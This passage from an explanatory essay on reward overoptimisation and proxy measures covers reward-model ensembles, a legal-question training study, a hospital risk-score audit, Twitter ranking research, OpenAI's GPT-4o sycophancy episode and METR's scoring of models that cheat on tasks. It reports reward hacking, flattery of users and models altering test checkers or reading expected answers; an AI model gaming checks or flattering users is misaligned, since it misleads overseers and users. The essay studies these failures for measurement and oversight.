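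The benefit depends on the reward models making different mistakes, as it did when the 100 options were scored twice in the previous section. Averaging five scores with independent errors would raise the average value of the chosen option from 1.77 to about 2.3. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would rise only to 1.85. Reward models trained on the same comparisons could easily have errors that similar, and a pessimistic rule can't detect a flaw that all of them share.

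Published results are broadly consistent with this. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which ensembles or pessimistic adjustments reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of one, from 2023, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Aouad and colleagues also cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that training on an ordinary reward model can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant answers. Without that coverage, a pessimistic method has the same difficulty as with logged data and may reject good answers only because they are unfamiliar.

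Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles may also speed up training, because when one reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the likely answers, another may separate them.

### A legal task with known answers

A researcher doesn't need a gold model if the questions have known answers. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy rewarded more citations, more legal jargon and longer responses, but not correct answers. They recorded a true reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

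During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

After training, the model had mostly stopped giving answers. The share of responses containing a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90% to 10.9%. Of the roughly 35 answers that remained, 65.7% were correct, compared with 55.6% before training, but 35 answers are too few to show whether the model's legal reasoning had changed.

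A 256-token limit on responses may explain much of this. The instructions put the answer at the end, and the proxy kept rewarding length beyond what fitted within the limit, so responses grew until there was often no room for the answer. Sahoo and Shenk did not repeat the test with a higher limit, and they trained the model only once.

The true reward stayed flat partly because it counted a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and no answer as 0. Before training, 50% of responses were right and 40% wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.04. The average changed little because a model that guesses, and is right about as often as it is wrong, scores about the same as one that never answers. Judged by the share of questions answered correctly, the model was much worse after training. Even when the right answers are known, someone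 has to decide how to score a missing answer.

Sahoo and Shenk had also designed a score to detect responses that looked more impressive than they were. It used the same features as the proxy, mainly length, so after training nearly every response scored close to the maximum and the score could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

### What a gold model leaves out

Gold-model experiments measure how far a proxy departs from another reward model. If both models have the same flaw, such as scoring long answers too highly, optimisation will exploit it and raise both scores. The experiment would then miss harm that a careful person would notice. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated, and theirs all had the same architecture. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different model families, which makes shared flaws less likely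 but doesn't rule them out, since developers often train on similar data.

A gold model also has errors. For the riddle about holes and water, the answer that the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 described a pothole. Its gold score was 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge, so the pothole was an improvement by the experiment's definition of the true objective.

The labels are also unrealistically consistent. A gold model gives the same answer the same score every time, while people get tired, change their minds and disagree with one another. Aouad and colleagues added random errors that reversed about a third of the labels, and the results still followed roughly the same curve. But random errors average out over many comparisons, whereas people's errors often favour the same kinds of answer. If most people choose confident or flattering answers, as users did with GPT-4o, more comparisons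 will train the reward model to reproduce that preference more accurately.

People can also be deceived, as with a robotic hand Gao and colleagues mention, which learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. Their experiments leave out this gap between what people approve and what they want, because the gold score is the objective by definition. Gao and colleagues also expected their models to be too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

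Replacing people with AI judges would make real training more like these experiments, but it would not close that gap. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy trained on an AI judge's scores inherits the judge's blind spots. If developers keep updating the policy and the judge together, the two may come to share blind spots, and the scores would then improve steadily despite them.

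## Deployed systems checked against a second measure

In a gold-model experiment, the researchers know the true objective because they chose it. Nobody has a score for the true objective of a system that real patients or users depend on, so an auditor can only compare the proxy with another imperfect measure, such as laboratory tests, survey answers or the impressions of people who have tried the product.

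### What agreement between two measures shows

Social scientists also have to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence and socioeconomic status. They call these things constructs. Jacobs and Wallach borrow two of the tests social scientists use to check their measures. The first is reliability, which means a measure gives about the same result each time if the construct hasn't changed. One model that rated teachers by their pupils' test scores gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, so it was probably unreliable.

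The second test is construct validity, or whether the measure captures what its users think it does. Jacobs and Wallach divide this into seven aspects:

| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything relevant to the construct, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? |
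| Discriminant validity | Does it accidentally pick up other constructs? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that went into neither the measure nor its design? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support interesting hypotheses about the construct? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? |

Validity is a matter of degree, so a measure can do well on some of these and badly on others.

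Convergent validity is often the easiest aspect to check, but agreement can mislead. Suppose the construct V has a variance of 1, and two measures each equal V plus an error that is unrelated to V. The correlation between the measures is

(1 + covariance of the errors) / (1 + variance of each error).

Two very different situations can produce the same correlation:

| | Variance of each error | Covariance of the errors | Correlation between measures | Correlation of each with V |
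|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unrelated errors | 0.11 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Large, shared errors | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

An analyst with only the two measures can't tell these situations apart. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can give "a false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, a score US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It would probably correlate with other scores that count arrests instead of crimes, but all of them would miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

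*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade other models' answers. These graders may share flaws, as reward models can.

Disagreement between two measures is often more useful than agreement. If their results clearly differ, at least one is wrong or they measure different things, although the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The best second measure is therefore one whose errors have different causes from the proxy's.

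### Health costs in place of health need

Many US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to find the patients who need the extra care most. Such software scores about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

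Outside auditors usually see only what a system does, but Obermeyer and colleagues also had the algorithm's input data, the quantity it was built to predict, and patients' later costs and health. Their records covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

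If the risk score had measured need equally well for Black and white patients, those with the same score would have been about equally sick. At the 97th percentile of risk, however, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and high blood pressure than white patients with the same score.

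The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked the predictions only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. Suppose each condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a white patient and $1,600 on a Black patient. A predicted cost of $8,000 then means four conditions for the white patient and five for the Black patient. Predicting costs more accurately would not close this gap.

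Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the same data, each with a different target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
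| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from costs to conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group, even though the three algorithms were similarly good at finding patients with high costs and poor health.

In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was predicting, so no hospital could have made them in advance.

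The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed that, at equal risk scores, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients, a total of 48,772 more. When the manufacturer and the researchers predicted a mixture of health and costs instead, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had the final say on most patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients predicted to have the most conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

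The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so the count could understate how sick Black patients were. The blood tests help because their errors have different causes from the errors in diagnoses and bills.

The hospital wanted to choose the patients whom the programme would help most, which requires estimating a treatment effect. The audit did not estimate this effect, because Obermeyer and colleagues, like the hospital, assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most. But a patient with one badly managed condition may gain more from extra appointments than some very sick patients would. To measure who benefits most, the hospital would have to assign some places at random.

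### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers outside a social media company often have to study its ranking algorithm using automated accounts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a common objection to this method, which is that the algorithm learns from what people engage with, so an audit without real users can't separate the algorithm's effects from users' preferences. Huszár and colleagues avoided this problem by using an experiment on about 2 million users, in which Twitter randomly gave some of them a chronological feed. They found that the ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones.

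That experiment showed what the ranking promoted, but not whether people were glad to see it. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users that question. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, while the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

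Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. Among other things, they said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. The table gives the average difference between the ranked tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |
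| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| User's opinion of the other political side after reading | −0.17 |

The first two differences are small. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be rated higher than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 52% of the time overall, and about 45% of the time for political tweets.

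The ranking had a clearer effect on how much people used Twitter. Cunningham and colleagues report that users Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the ranked feed. An algorithm can therefore keep people reading much longer without choosing tweets they say they value much more.

The participants weren't typical of Twitter users. For example, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey from 2020, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because users tend to follow accounts it has shown them, and people who post learn to write the kinds of posts it promotes. The study may therefore understate how much the algorithm changes what people read.

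Participants' own politics could have affected whether they thought a tweet was angry or hostile, so Milli and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same questions about the tweets' content. It gave similar results. The agreement is useful because a language model and a survey participant probably make different mistakes. GPT-4 could not be used to check whether participants wanted to see a tweet, because only they could say.

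### Can we trust what people say they want?

The usual objection to surveys is that people's choices are better evidence of what they want than their answers are. Someone can easily say she wants serious journalism, but she may spend the evening reading gossip. An algorithm that followed her answers might give her a feed she never opened.

Engagement is hard to interpret. People may linger on a post because it shocked them or reply because it made them angry. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at an awards ceremony. She might be interested in the celebrity, the ceremony or the dress, and the platform can only find out by asking her.

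Answers also depend on the wording. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop often got quite different answers from asking "Does this post make you angry?" and asking whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, people rarely gave anything below a 4. A YouTube survey dealt with this by offering four positive options, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", and only one negative option.

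A platform can test several wordings of a survey question and keep the one whose answers agree best with its other measures of quality. That agreement is then not independent support for those measures, because it was the reason for choosing the wording. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

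Another objection is that giving people what they ask for may be bad for everyone else. Milli and colleagues built a hypothetical feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

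The researchers could largely avoid this by changing how they broke ties. Many tweets had the same rating, since the only options were yes, no and indifferent. When the researchers favoured the less hostile of two equally wanted tweets, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not narrow to one side. This tie-break goes beyond what participants asked for, so someone has to decide that reducing hostility is worthwhile. The test also drew on only 20 tweets per person, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform could choose from many more, perhaps including civil tweets from the other side that people would be happy to read.

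### What platforms use besides engagement

Most platforms already combine engagement with other signals. At Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, 18 people, mostly from seven large platforms, discussed what these signals can do.

| Signal | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | A classifier's estimate that a post is clickbait | Someone has to define quality |
| Survey about a post | "Is this post worth your time?" | Few answers, which depend on wording |
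| User control | A "see less like this" button | Few people use it, and some abuse it |
| Diversity of engagement | Likes from people who usually disagree | Measures quality only indirectly |

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook included predicted answers to its "worth your time" survey question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, although Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

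Facebook users leave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, when Facebook added a signal based on negative reactions to its ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

Whether people use a control can depend heavily on the default, so it is an imperfect measure of their preferences. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on. When Meta hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. An analyst could conclude from the first figure that almost nobody wants to hide likes, and from the second that about a third of people do.

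Surveys can also reveal problems that a classifier would miss. Meta regularly asked users whether they had experienced bullying or other harms in the past week. A classifier may not detect bullying when the harm depends on the history between two people, but the victim will usually recognise it.

Comparing signals within an existing feed is difficult because the feed has already filtered the posts. Suppose a platform has 400 posts, 100 for each combination of high or low engagement and high or low quality, so engagement and quality are unrelated. The feed shows every post except the 100 that are low on both. In the feed, half of the high-engagement posts are high quality, but all of the low-engagement posts are. An auditor who saw only the feed would wrongly conclude that engaging posts tend to be lower quality in general.

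In Facebook's 2020 experiment with a chronological feed, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%. Facebook's ranking also included terms that demoted such sources, so the comparison doesn't show that ranking by engagement improves quality.

Workshop participants still believed that engagement and quality often conflict. Some of the evidence avoids both problems. For example, an internal Facebook analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality under the company's own scoring system. That finding depends on how Facebook defined quality and which posts it analysed.

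### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

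Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. A made-up example shows how several such changes can still cause trouble together. Suppose two possible answers have the following scores, and training favours whichever has the higher weighted average:

| Answer | Main score | Thumbs score | Average with no weight on thumbs | With 20% | With 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 5 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
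| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

If two changes each moved 20% of the weight to thumbs ratings, a team that tested either change alone would see the candid answer win, but the flattering answer would win with both changes.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. It had no test for flattery, which its published guidelines for the model discouraged. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

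The A/B test was a weak check for flattery because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the training reward. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on the ratings produces more flattery, and the extra thumbs-up then count as an improvement in the A/B test, so the test shares the reward's error.

As a different kind of check, OpenAI employees with experience of designing models had spent time talking to the new version, and some said it felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and didn't specifically identify flattery. OpenAI followed the positive numbers despite these vague doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

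The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can now block a launch even when the A/B test looks good.
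- Tests for flattery will become part of the launch process.
- Employees' impressions will count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not promise in either statement to stop training on thumbs ratings. Long-term satisfaction may be a better target than an immediate rating, but someone could be satisfied for years with a chatbot that always agreed with them.

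The incident clearly shows that a harmful update can pass offline tests and an A/B test. OpenAI's explanation for it is less certain, because the company called it an early assessment and published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. OpenAI also had reasons to present itself well, although it did admit to overruling its own testers, which reflected badly on it.

It is also hard to say how much weight testers' doubts should get in future, because OpenAI's account does not show how often their past doubts were right. If nine of every ten updates that worried them turned out fine, blocking all such updates would delay nine good ones for each bad one stopped. That might still be worthwhile for a product that OpenAI said 500 million people used each week.

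### What flattering answers do to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to test how flattery affects the people who receive it. An incident can't establish this because nobody chose at random who would be flattered. The researchers first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

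Two experiments with 1,604 participants then compared flattering answers with less flattering ones. In one, participants talked to a model about a real conflict in their own lives. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

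A developer who trained on such ratings would therefore make these outcomes worse while seeing satisfaction rise. The experiments measured people's stated intentions, so they don't show how many would later have apologised. Some participants may also have been in the right.

### When a model can cheat on the test

Developers also need a second measure when they want to know how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

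A model cheats when it gets a task marked as complete without doing it as intended. For example, it might find the expected answers in a file or alter the program that checks its work. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It completes 40 as intended, cheats on 20 and fails 40.

| How the tester scores cheating | Success rate | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 40% | Less than 40 hours |
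| Leaves those attempts out | 50% | 40 hours |
| As success | 60% | More than 40 hours |

None of these rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may underestimate its ability. Leaving those attempts out assumes the model would have done about as well on them as on the others, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard.

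Running more tasks would reduce the chance error in each figure but would not bring the three figures closer together. A tester could instead remove the opportunity to cheat and rerun the tasks. This would help only if the tester had found all the ways to cheat, and a more capable model may find ones the tester missed. The score becomes least reliable where the model is best at raising it, as with an overoptimised reward model.

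Reviewers also have to decide what counts as cheating. Using an existing software library saves work and is usually acceptable, while copying a hidden solution is not. There may be many cases in between, so two careful reviewers could count different numbers of cheating cases.

### Which failures become public

Any user could notice GPT-4o's flattery within a few minutes and post an example online. Finding the bias in the health-cost algorithm took an audit of tens of thousands of medical records, because a patient who has only one score and can't compare it with anyone else's couldn't have noticed the bias.

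Failures that become public are therefore likely to be easy to notice. Suppose companies have 10 failures that users can see within days, and the public learns about 8 of them. They also have 40 slow or hidden failures, and the public learns about 2 of those. Someone reading the news would think 80% of failures are quick and visible, when the true share is 20%.

The public evidence also depends on which documents have been released or leaked. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that recent leaks helped them collect as much evidence as they did, and much of it concerns Facebook. This may make Facebook look worse than competitors whose documents never leaked. It may also make Facebook look more careful, because the same documents describe its attempts to measure harm.

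Failures can be overrepresented in published work because they are interesting, as participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop suspected was true of sign reversals. But companies also have reasons to keep embarrassing results private. We don't know which effect is larger, so we can't tell whether to adjust a published failure rate up or down.

Successful checks leave even less public evidence. If OpenAI's testers had stopped nine bad updates before the GPT-4o one, the public would probably know only about the GPT-4o failure.

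Researchers can reduce selection within a study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Milli and colleagues did this and reported all 26 outcomes they tested. One of their five main predictions failed. They had expected Twitter's ranking to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, but it increased all four emotions.

Preregistration doesn't help with choosing which systems to study. For that, a company could audit a random sample of its launches, including those that seem to have gone well. If it audited 100 launches and found problems with 3, it could estimate a failure rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%. That estimate would still include only the failures that its second measure could detect. If the hospital had checked a random sample of risk scores against later costs, for example, it would have concluded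 that the algorithm was working well.
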